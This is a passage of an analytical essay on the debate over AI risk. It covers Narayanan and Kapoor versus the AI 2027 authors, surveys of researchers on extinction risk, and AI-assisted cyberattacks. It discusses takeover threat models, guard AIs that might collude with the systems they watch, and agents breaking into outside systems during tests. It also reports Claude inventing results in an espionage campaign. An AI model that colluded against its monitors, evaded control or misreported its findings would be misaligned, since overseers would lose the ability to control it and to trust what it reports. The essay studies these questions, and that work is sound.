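They expect the first three groups to help however AI develops. They acknowledge that spreading AI could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend spreading it cautiously and being ready to change course.

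They also doubt that nonproliferation can work. The knowledge needed to train capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would have to enforce the limits ever more harshly. Dependence on a few models would also create single points of failure. In the 2000s, worms spread around the world because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in one popular AI model could similarly affect every product built on it. If someone leaked a restricted model, a society that had relied on restriction would have few other defences.

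They also object on moral grounds, arguing that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to develop AI is such a restriction, but spending public money on defences isn't. They report that many scholars opposed SB 1047 for this reason and not out of self-interest.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with critics that governments invest far too little in protection against disasters such as pandemics. Resilience therefore relies on incomplete downstream defences, and limits on the most dangerous models could give governments time to strengthen them.

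The legal scholar Paul Ohm, in a mostly admiring review for Jotwell in June 2026, criticizes "AI as Normal Technology" for relying too much on resilience and doing too little about the few investors and companies that profit from AI. But he praises the word "normal" for putting the burden of proof on people who predict something unprecedented. How much proof to demand still depends on the decision being made, as it did in the dispute between Ng and Tegmark.

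### The AI Futures Project's objections

The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, replied in the summer of 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. In it, Scott Alexander and colleagues predict that within two to ten years AI will improve itself until it can do things that Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor's September guide does not answer the critique point by point, because they thought it mostly talked past them. Some of their answers come from earlier debates, and they do not directly answer a few of the objections.

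Alexander and colleagues agree that access limits and monitoring can control AI that is roughly as capable as people, but doubt that they would work on AI that is much smarter. A good password protects people from ordinary criminals but not from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Organisations that face such opponents use computer security but also try to make sure that their staff are loyal. Alignment is the equivalent for AI, and Alexander and colleagues think Narayanan and Kapoor neglect it.

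In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't "seem particularly hard". Narayanan had given his reasons in June 2025, in Limitless Podcast's *AI DEBATE* (2025) with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*. He argued that people should design AI systems to guard against each other, so that people never have to face all the systems at once. Alexander and colleagues object that if the guards are misaligned too, they might make a deal with the system they are supposed to stop. Byrnes made a similar criticism of LeCun's good AI.

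On the Limitless Podcast, Kokotajlo accepted that a system of checks could work in principle, but expected AI companies to invest too little in it. Narayanan answered that this mattered less than Kokotajlo thought, because the hospitals, law firms and banks that use AI would have to develop their own controls, since the law holds them responsible for mistakes. He cited a Canadian ruling that Air Canada had to compensate a customer who lost money after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information.

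This answer covers only AI that customers use, whereas *AI 2027* places the start of the danger inside the companies that develop AI. A developer can use a new model for its own research before any hospital has access to it. Narayanan conceded that if AI capabilities accelerated massively and control research did not, "we're in a bad place". He and Kapoor revised parts of their position in September 2026, after AI agents broke into outside systems during developers' tests.

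Kapoor debated Eli Lifland, another co-author of *AI 2027*, in May 2025. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Kapoor expected people to have an important role in monitoring and checking AI. Lifland thought this would last only until AI became better at monitoring than people. If Lifland is right, people could lose control without any AI system escaping, because they would gradually hand over the monitoring themselves.

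### How carefully organisations adopt AI

Alexander and colleagues also dispute the claim that organisations trust AI only after it has proved itself. Shortly before they wrote, an untested update had led the chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. Its owner took it down only briefly. That summer the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, including Grok's developer. Alexander and colleagues concluded that the boldest users, not the most careful, will decide how fast AI spreads.

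They also cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that such figures can be misleading. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included routine work such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Doctors are also subject to malpractice law and professional codes.

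The reply is reasonable for doctors, whose profession punishes carelessness. It doesn't explain why Grok's developer could release an untested update, or why armed forces would be as careful as doctors.

Alexander and colleagues consider the military central to any arms race, so they don't think an analysis that omits it can dismiss the danger. The American military depends on AI from civilian companies, which gives the government a reason not to restrain them. Narayanan told the podcast that an arms race is a choice, and that forecasts like *AI 2027* can encourage one by convincing each country that its rival will race. Kokotajlo said this was his biggest worry about having published the scenario, but that the companies would use the threat of China to argue against regulation anyway. Narayanan's point gives governments a reason to avoid a race but doesn't show that they will, and he acknowledged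 that mutual fear has always led countries into wars.

### Speculative risk and nonproliferation under attack

The AI Futures Project raised two objections to the idea of speculative risk. Alexander and colleagues first argued that the distinction between nuclear war and AI takeover is less clear than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent, and two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. Unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan, could also change these estimates. Alexander and colleagues accept that AI is harder to forecast but call this a difference of degree.

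Alexander and colleagues then argued that even a speculative risk can deserve urgent action, and that Narayanan and Kapoor wrongly treat great uncertainty as a reason to act as if there were no danger. They compared this to early March 2020, when some people extrapolated the spread of the new coronavirus and expected a pandemic, while others thought this required too many unproven assumptions and lost time waiting for proof.

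This criticism is partly unfair. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend research, early-warning systems and incident reports, which would make no sense if the danger were certainly zero. But they usually oppose policies that would reduce the risk of takeover while increasing the concentration of power. They also never say how likely takeover would have to be to change their minds.

Alexander and colleagues' best argument against the ranking is that systemic harms can be speculative too. Nobody knows whether AI will increase or reduce social trust, and research might find out, so by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition this risk is as speculative as takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor might answer that earlier technologies caused inequality and upheaval, but no machine has ever seized power. That history is a good reason to expect some systemic harm, but it doesn't show that AI will cause every harm on their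 list. The guide contains no direct reply to either criticism of speculative risk.

It also doesn't answer the objection that Narayanan and Kapoor misrepresent nonproliferation. Alexander and colleagues say they don't want to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. They expect the companies' models to become dangerous long before open ones do, and would rather regulate those companies or have the United States and China agree to slow down. Such an agreement could reduce the risk of takeover without strengthening the leading companies. If so, the two kinds of defence conflict less than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, although the conflict remains for licences and bans on open models.

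Alexander and colleagues also doubt that spreading AI widely would help governments respond to a shock. They point out that a government trying to cut off money to terrorists would find it easier to deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The comparison supports central control only when the government knows what to block. If a society has to discover an unfamiliar attack, it may be better off with many independent researchers who can study the models.

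### Where the two teams agree

The two teams published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), on 12 November 2025. They agree that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests miss. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to give none of them enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also oppose autonomous AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons and data centres.

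This weakens the argument from gradual trust. If tests often miss misalignment, a good record in less important work is poor evidence that a system is safe in more important work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have to rely more on limiting the system's power. They still expect such limits to work, while *AI 2027* predicts that they will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

The joint statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the normal technology view will have failed if someone develops and deploys such a system within a decade. They don't expect this, because they think AI can reach that level only through long experience in the real world. In their guide, they had already written that their whole thesis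 might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself.

Both teams also expected AI to be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. They were too cautious, since AI was already proving major new theorems in 2026. Their mistake doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would change society slowly even if its capabilities grew quickly. Mathematics also needs none of the real-world experience that they consider the main obstacle. A more serious challenge to their view would be an AI system that learned an unfamiliar job as quickly as a capable new employee and then did it reliably without supervision.

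## 2023 to 2026: What surveys of AI researchers show

In his first reply to the extinction warning, Ng cited Chris Manning's view that a large, quiet majority of the field considers the risks of AI manageable. Surveys support this only in part. Researchers choose malicious use as their greatest AI worry about three times as often as existential risk. But their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or something comparable is 5 or 10 per cent, far above Ng's figure of one in ten million.

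### Surveys published in 2026

The most recent result is from November 2026, when Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable models). Opinion was more evenly divided in October 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower pace and 38 per cent a faster one.

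The two surveys used different questions, so comparing them can't show exactly how far opinion has moved. A person who wants slower AI progress could fear either misuse or loss of control, because a delay would give banks time to prepare for AI-written fraud and safety researchers time to work on control. But wanting slower progress sets most of the researchers who were asked apart from LeCun, who argues that rapid progress keeps good people's AI ahead of criminals'.

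In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may change their ratings. The participants were specialists in AI risk, so they may worry about it more than machine learning researchers in general.

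They put the chance of a catastrophe from "dangerous capabilities" within five years at 21.5 per cent, if governments and companies took no new precautions. Catastrophes included events far short of extinction, such as those causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Weapons and cyberattacks came third for severity, after dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers or states.

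This ranking doesn't show whether the experts feared misuse or takeover more, because one of its categories covers both. The weapons and cyberattacks category includes only deliberate use by people, but the dangerous capabilities category includes deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether a criminal or a misaligned system causes the harm. The experts also estimated the risks that would remain if people took practical precautions. They still gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Three of those were environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power, which are closer to the systemic harms that Narayanan and Kapoor put first than to misuse or takeover.

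### What researchers worry about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a survey that University College London (UCL) ran in summer 2024 and first described in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The team emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, 77 per cent of them from people at universities or research organisations.

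One question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, and could put an answer in as many as three. The results most relevant to misuse and takeover were:

| Category | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional harm by criminals or members of the public | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
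| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Manipulation | Use of AI to influence or control people | 1.9% |
| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning | 1.0% |
| Fraud | Scams and deception | 0.9% |

The UCL team's "misuse" category includes honest mistakes, so its "malicious use" category is a closer match for deliberate harm. One answer in the "malicious use" category comes very close to the position of Etzioni and his allies. The respondent feared bad actors, armed forces and greedy companies, but was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself".

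O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only 3 per cent of researchers put existential risk first, and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The 3 per cent figure depends partly on how the team divided the answers. Existential risk, alignment and disempowerment together account for up to 8.4 per cent, and malicious use, manipulation and fraud for up to 13.4 per cent, so misuse still leads, but by much less than three to one.

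A person's greatest worry also reveals little about their other worries. Karanam, a member of the UCL team, answers the title question of the article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". But if asked for their greatest worry, a researcher who fears disinformation most and takeover almost as much would give the same answer as one who fears disinformation most and thinks takeover is impossible.

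Only 4 per cent of the survey's written answers named privacy as the greatest worry, but 65 per cent of researchers chose the use of personal data without consent when they could pick several harms from a list, according to Tech Brew (2025). On the same list, 77 per cent chose misinformation and 59 per cent chose cybercrime. A harm that few researchers name as their greatest worry can still concern many of them, so the 3 per cent for existential risk doesn't show that they reject takeover.

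### How likely researchers think extinction is

Only a direct question about AI takeover can show whether researchers reject that scenario. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues invited everyone they could reach who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before to take a survey. They offered each participant $50, and 2,778 people (15 per cent) took part.

Some of the surveyed researchers rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" was 86 per cent for the spread of false information, 79 per cent for manipulation of public opinion, and 73 per cent each for dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers controlling their populations. These are largely fears of misuse. The ratings combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so a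 common but limited harm can score as high as a rare disaster.

Grace and colleagues also asked each participant for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", using one of three wordings chosen at random:

- **Caused by future AI advances.** The median answer was 5 per cent and the average 16.2 per cent.
- **Caused by future AI advances within 100 years.** The median was again 5 per cent, and the average was 14.4 per cent.
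- **Caused by human inability to control future advanced AI.** The median was 10 per cent and the average 19.4 per cent.

Only the question about control is specifically about something like takeover. A researcher who thinks machines will always obey could still answer 5 per cent to the more general questions, because a terrorist might use AI to design a plague. But the control question got the highest median, so most people who answered it were not rejecting takeover scenarios. The greater concern about false information is consistent with this, since a researcher can rank misuse first and still give extinction a 5 per cent chance.

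Some participants still share Ng and LeCun's scepticism. In a separate question about AI that outperforms people at every task, 58 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, at least a 5 per cent chance. The other 42 per cent gave a lower figure, though someone who says 3 per cent probably wouldn't dismiss the danger as science fiction. About 55 per cent thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

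The participants also rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely of 11 traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043. But 54 per cent considered alignment a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 70 per cent wanted society to give safety research more priority.

### How wording changes the answers

In the three extinction questions, the median estimate for extinction through loss of control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI by any route. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of those routes and can't be more likely than all of them together. Grace and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2022. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to make a disaster easier to imagine and therefore more believable.

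The survey's forecasts of progress varied even more with the wording. Participants gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every *occupation*, they put the even chance at 2116.

Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning. If AI researchers react the same way, a median of 5 per cent could be far higher than the one they would give after thinking about small probabilities.

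Katja Grace, who leads the survey, doubts this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that someone who thinks the risk is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Her argument only addresses rounding, and people can also sincerely overestimate a risk they have rarely considered. She accepts that it is unclear how many participants had literal extinction in mind, since the question also covered severe disempowerment.

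AI researchers are not skilled forecasters. In 2023 they expected AI to need about 22 years to prove theorems worthy of leading mathematics journals and 27 years to solve a famous open problem, but AI was already proving major new theorems in 2026. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. LeCun's low opinion of current methods was therefore common in the field, but researchers had underestimated these methods before, which matters when weighing their support for his view.

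### Who takes part

Most researchers don't respond to surveys, and those who do may differ from the rest. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of self-selection. People who chose to attend an event on existential risk at Harvard answered almost the same question about extinction that researchers had answered in 2023. The attendees' median answer before the event was about 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the researchers.

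Grace and colleagues tried to avoid this by describing their survey only as about the future of AI progress. They then compared samples of people who had and hadn't responded. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69 per cent as likely to take part as the average, and those in industry were 61 per cent as likely. The survey is therefore weaker evidence about senior academics, the group that includes the best-known sceptics. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face also criticised the survey for leaving out conferences on AI ethics, where researchers might have had different priorities.

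AI Impacts' best evidence against a serious bias is that participants who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median probability of 5 per cent for extinction or severe disempowerment. These participants had no obvious reason to join a survey to raise the alarm.

Roughly 1,560 people who had published at leading venues gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation considered the risk negligible, this group would make up about 8 per cent of those invited at working email addresses. That is a minority, but far too many people to dismiss as a few attention-seekers or company founders promoting their products.

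The UCL survey is larger but had a lower response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 responses they analysed amount to 4.3 per cent of the people they emailed. They acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

### Familiarity with the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated the beliefs behind experts' disagreements about existential risk from AI. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses, or about 10 per cent.

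The answers formed two clusters. Participants who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could always turn them off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Of all participants, 51 per cent expected such a drive. Etzioni's description of AI agents as "still tools" fits the first view.

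Overall, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated, but 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Field's statements didn't separate catastrophes caused by malicious people from those caused by AI itself, so the results don't show which worried participants more.

Field also tested how well participants knew the ideas behind the warnings. Only 21 per cent had a good or fairly good knowledge of instrumental convergence, the argument that power helps with almost any goal. Of that group, 29 per cent believed future AI would be a tool without its own goals, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Grace and colleagues similarly found that the median probability given for extinction or severe disempowerment was 9 per cent among people who had thought a lot about the social effects of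 smarter-than-human machines, and 5 per cent among those who had thought little about them.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from ignorance of the research rather than disagreement with it. The evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. People who already fear AI also have more reason to read about it. About a tenth of the participants were safety researchers, who already knew the terms, and most of them were recruited through a fellowship that Field took part in.

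Field's own experiment also gives the explanation little support. Participants read either a warning about advanced technology or a news article about preventing malicious use of AI, chosen at random, and their opinions barely changed. A short passage may be too little to change anyone's mind, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

The best-known sceptics know the argument that AI could take over and think it is wrong. LeCun argued with Russell about instrumental convergence in 2019, and Narayanan and Kapoor answered the paperclip story at length.

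## November 2025 to December 2026: Cyberattacks by people using AI

Until late 2025, LeCun, Ng and the others mostly discussed AI cyberattacks as a possibility. Then Anthropic reported that spies had used its model to break into companies and government agencies, and within a year such attacks were common enough for governments to issue warnings. Although these academics see bad actors as the danger, LeCun accused Anthropic of spreading fear. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that the danger was real and focused their arguments on how to address it.

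### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude to attack other organisations' computers. It blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), the group tried to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

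Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack and decided which data to take. At one stage the model worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes. This was misuse, since people with bad intent planned the campaign and used the model to carry it out.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything it reported. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

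Anthropic also concluded that less experienced groups might now be able to run attacks on this scale. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because these attackers were well funded and professionally organised. But they relied mostly on freely available software, not their own secret tools, which makes the conclusion more plausible. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent measures the amount of work and not its importance, since ten minutes spent choosing the right target may matter more than hours of automated searching.

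Each task the attackers gave Claude looked legitimate on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar point about phishing in April. But the sustained activity eventually exposed the group, and Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, closing accounts and notifying victims. The developer of an open-weight model could not have monitored the activity or closed the accounts.

### LeCun's charge of regulatory capture

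After Anthropic published its findings, the US senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation of AI. LeCun, who was then about to leave Meta, publicly objected. He accused companies like Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would shut out open-source competitors, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, also accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

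The charge doesn't settle whether the campaign happened as described, because a company can have a selfish motive for publishing something true. LeCun had some reason for doubt, since Anthropic did not name the victims and outsiders had no access to its records. But Anthropic also admitted that its safeguards had failed for a time and that its model had invented results. A company trying only to advertise its product's power would have left those admissions out.

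The campaign gives little support for banning open models, because the spies used a closed one. It shows that a company's control over its model doesn't prevent misuse, though it lets the company intervene once it notices.

Anthropic argued that the abilities that help attackers also make Claude valuable for defence, a conclusion LeCun might have welcomed. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the evidence. This is a small example of LeCun's idea of good AI working against bad AI, although Claude had not prevented the break-ins it helped to investigate.

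### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to repair as many flaws as possible before other developers had models of similar ability.

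Anthropic and LeCun both want defenders to have better AI than attackers. LeCun expects good people to stay ahead if everyone has access to AI. Anthropic tried to give defenders a lead by releasing the model only to them.

The security company Aisle soon questioned whether the lead existed. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how Aisle took flaws that Anthropic had publicised, isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight found the flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The smallest cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight worked out the full explanation.

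A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still flagged the FreeBSD code as vulnerable after programmers had fixed it. Aisle tested each model on the fixed code three times, and only one of the six models whose results it listed classified the code as safe every time.

False alarms matter because most code is sound. Suppose one piece of code in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and a model flags every flawed piece but also half of the sound ones. Its user gets about 500 false alarms for each real flaw. Fort replied that a good system built around the model can filter these out and matters more than the model. Aisle runs such a system, so it benefits from this conclusion, though the conclusion may still be right.

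Fort also acknowledged that the tests did not show that open models could find and exploit a flaw from start to finish. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the small models had been told where to look and given hints about what to look for. Aisle answered part of this objection a week after its first tests, reporting in *System Over Model* that small models searching a whole body of code, rather than a preselected passage, found the same FreeBSD flaw and some new ones that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. But finding a flaw is only part of an attack. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, despite its title, also mentions an audit in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could build working attacks by itself.

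On 9 April, LeCun wrote "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion" in reply to a post from Aisle, according to NewsX (2026). He argued that smaller, cheaper models could probably do similar work.

Aisle's tests don't support such a sweeping dismissal. Fort said that Anthropic's work was important and that the kind of results it described were real. He disputed only that they depended on one restricted model. If cheap open models can do much of the same analysis, Anthropic's product is less special but the danger of misuse is greater, because criminals can run those models too and nobody can withdraw them once they are released. LeCun's argument is a good reason to doubt that withholding Mythos would keep its abilities from attackers for long, but it doesn't make attackers less of a concern.

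Like LeCun, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is a well-known critic of language models, but he took the danger from Mythos more seriously. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he wrote that a system "doesn’t have to be AGI to carry risks" and might wreak havoc even if it is unreliable outside coding and mathematics. He praised Anthropic's restraint and wanted government oversight because other companies might be less restrained.

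### Bengio's reading

Bengio accepted the threat as described but objected to who was managing it. He told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, that it made no sense for "private individuals" to decide the fate of everyone else's infrastructure. Anthropic's first partners were all American, and the Bank of England had to press the company to let British banks use Mythos. Bengio wanted a regulator for advanced AI similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, and an international agreement that included China.

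LeCun also fears that a few companies will have too much power, but he would publish the models. Bengio warned that open models could prove more dangerous than Mythos, since users can remove their safeguards. He estimated that the best Chinese models, many of them open, were about six months behind the best American ones. He also thought AI was changing the security of open-source software. Public code has long been considered secure because many people can inspect it, but an AI system can now search it for weaknesses much faster than they can.

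Bengio's estimate partly supports both sides. Six months is a short time to repair the world's software, which makes open models more alarming and limits what any one company can achieve by keeping its own model private.

### Ng and The Batch

*Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Problem, Dark DNA Unveiled, Pitfalls for Assistive Models*, an unsigned article in Ng's newsletter The Batch, says Anthropic's caution about Mythos may be justified but has "elements of a publicity stunt". It compares the announcement with OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of disinformation and spam. The comparison is a fair warning about hype, but Mythos, unlike GPT-2, had found flaws in working software that programmers then had to repair.

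The article predicts that defenders will win in the long term, because software becomes more secure when its makers can find flaws easily. It calls the transition "tricky" because advanced attackers may use tools that defenders have not yet adopted. Ng told the Senate much the same in 2023.

In his own letter in that issue, which was about jobs, Ng criticised gloomy forecasts by people who want to show how powerful their AI is. He returned to the motives of AI companies in a video interview that August. According to a summary in The AI Wire, he repeated his charge that large laboratories spread fear to obtain rules that burden their rivals, and added that the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons had "no basis in fact". He also accused companies of cherry-picking incidents. That is a reasonable complaint about claims of how common attacks are, but a single well-documented attack is enough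 to show that they are possible.

### The American limits on foreign access

By June 2026 the US government was blocking foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable and Mythos 5. LeCun attacked the policy at the VivaTech conference in Paris. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." He considered the ban an instrument of American power and expected it to have little effect because many new Chinese models were open. Ng also complained in 2026 that the US government and Anthropic had both shown their power to control access to AI.

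Days later, at the United Nations, LeCun called such limits "medieval obscurantism", according to the transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). He acknowledged that some of his friends disagreed. He dismissed the danger of cyberattacks without discussing the espionage campaign or Mythos.

His criticism of the ban is stronger than his dismissal of the danger, because a rule that sorts users by nationality denies a French hospital a useful defensive tool without stopping an American criminal. Anthropic later moved towards sorting users by purpose. In October 2026 it opened an expanded programme that let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models.

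### Kapoor and Narayanan answer Derek Thompson

Kapoor and Narayanan had to consider whether attacks by AI users undermined the idea of AI as a normal technology. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praised their 2025 essay as one of the wisest he had read about AI, then asked what would follow if it was wrong. They replied in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, Thompson accepts that AI will change employment slowly, but thinks AI is abnormal because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee. In their reading, he thinks this justifies "extraordinary" rules to stop companies from selling some products.

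Kapoor and Narayanan answer that they never relied on slow adoption to prevent misuse. They use it to explain why AI won't quickly replace workers, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for a whole organisation to change. Their argument about misuse depends on the offence-defence balance and on how well society prepares.

This concession matters because many readers are reassured that a normal technology takes decades to spread. Slow adoption may even help attackers. A hospital is the kind of organisation that Kapoor and Narayanan expect to adopt AI slowly, but a criminal gang can start using AI against the hospital immediately.

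#### Automated bug-finding

Their main evidence that defenders can cope is the history of software that searches other programs for flaws. Besides fuzzers, this software includes symbolic execution engines, which work out which inputs send a program down each possible path. For years these tools have found flaws on a scale no person can match, and anyone could download them.

Earlier bug-finding tools did not give criminals the upper hand, because defenders had the same tools, provided most of the funding for them, and could use them better with their deeper access to the systems being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the security field has already adapted to one leap from human to "superhuman" bug-finding without extraordinary government action. They write that language models bring real improvements but build on decades of such tools.

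The history shows that a powerful tool can favour defence even when everyone has it. But a fuzzer typically shows only that a program has failed, and a skilled person then has to work out why and whether an attacker could exploit the failure. The shortage of such people protected everyone else. Unlike a fuzzer, Mythos can do much of their work, and in the espionage campaign Claude also did most of the tactical work that followed.

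Deeper access also mainly helps the people who write software. A school that only runs the software has to wait for a patch and then install it. Until the school installs it, the discovery of the flaw may have made the school less safe, because attackers can study the published patch to learn what the flaw was.

Kapoor and Narayanan think AI might again upset the balance between attackers and defenders. When worms first spread across the internet, attackers briefly had a great advantage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as being at "real risk". They call Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They want AI-assisted security testing for these organisations too, and rewards for people who report flaws in software outside the technology industry.

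#### The case against extraordinary action

Thompson did not define extraordinary action, so Kapoor and Narayanan proposed three marks of it. An intervention needs a stronger justification the more of them it has:

- **It is precautionary.** The government restricts an activity because of harm it expects, without clear evidence that the harm will occur, and perhaps when milder measures would work.
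- **It burdens people who did not cause the harm.** A ban on releasing a model falls on its developer and honest users, not just on criminals.
- **It bypasses normal government.** A president acts by emergency declaration or executive order, for example, and avoids the legislature.

They argue that such action would be burdensome and achieve little. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military force. Those controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for longer, governments would have to restrict open models, license new releases and perhaps control what researchers publish. Each later technology with dangerous uses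 could lead to demands for the same measures.

Kapoor and Narayanan offer two precedents. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted the export of encryption software and wanted a way to read private messages, on the grounds that encryption would help criminals. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

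Both are cases where officials overestimated a danger or underestimated a benefit. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention a less convenient case, in which dynamite terrorism led to a lasting expansion of federal surveillance. Encryption is also an unusually favourable comparison because its main use is defensive, while an AI agent that can find flaws can help thieves as well as its owner.

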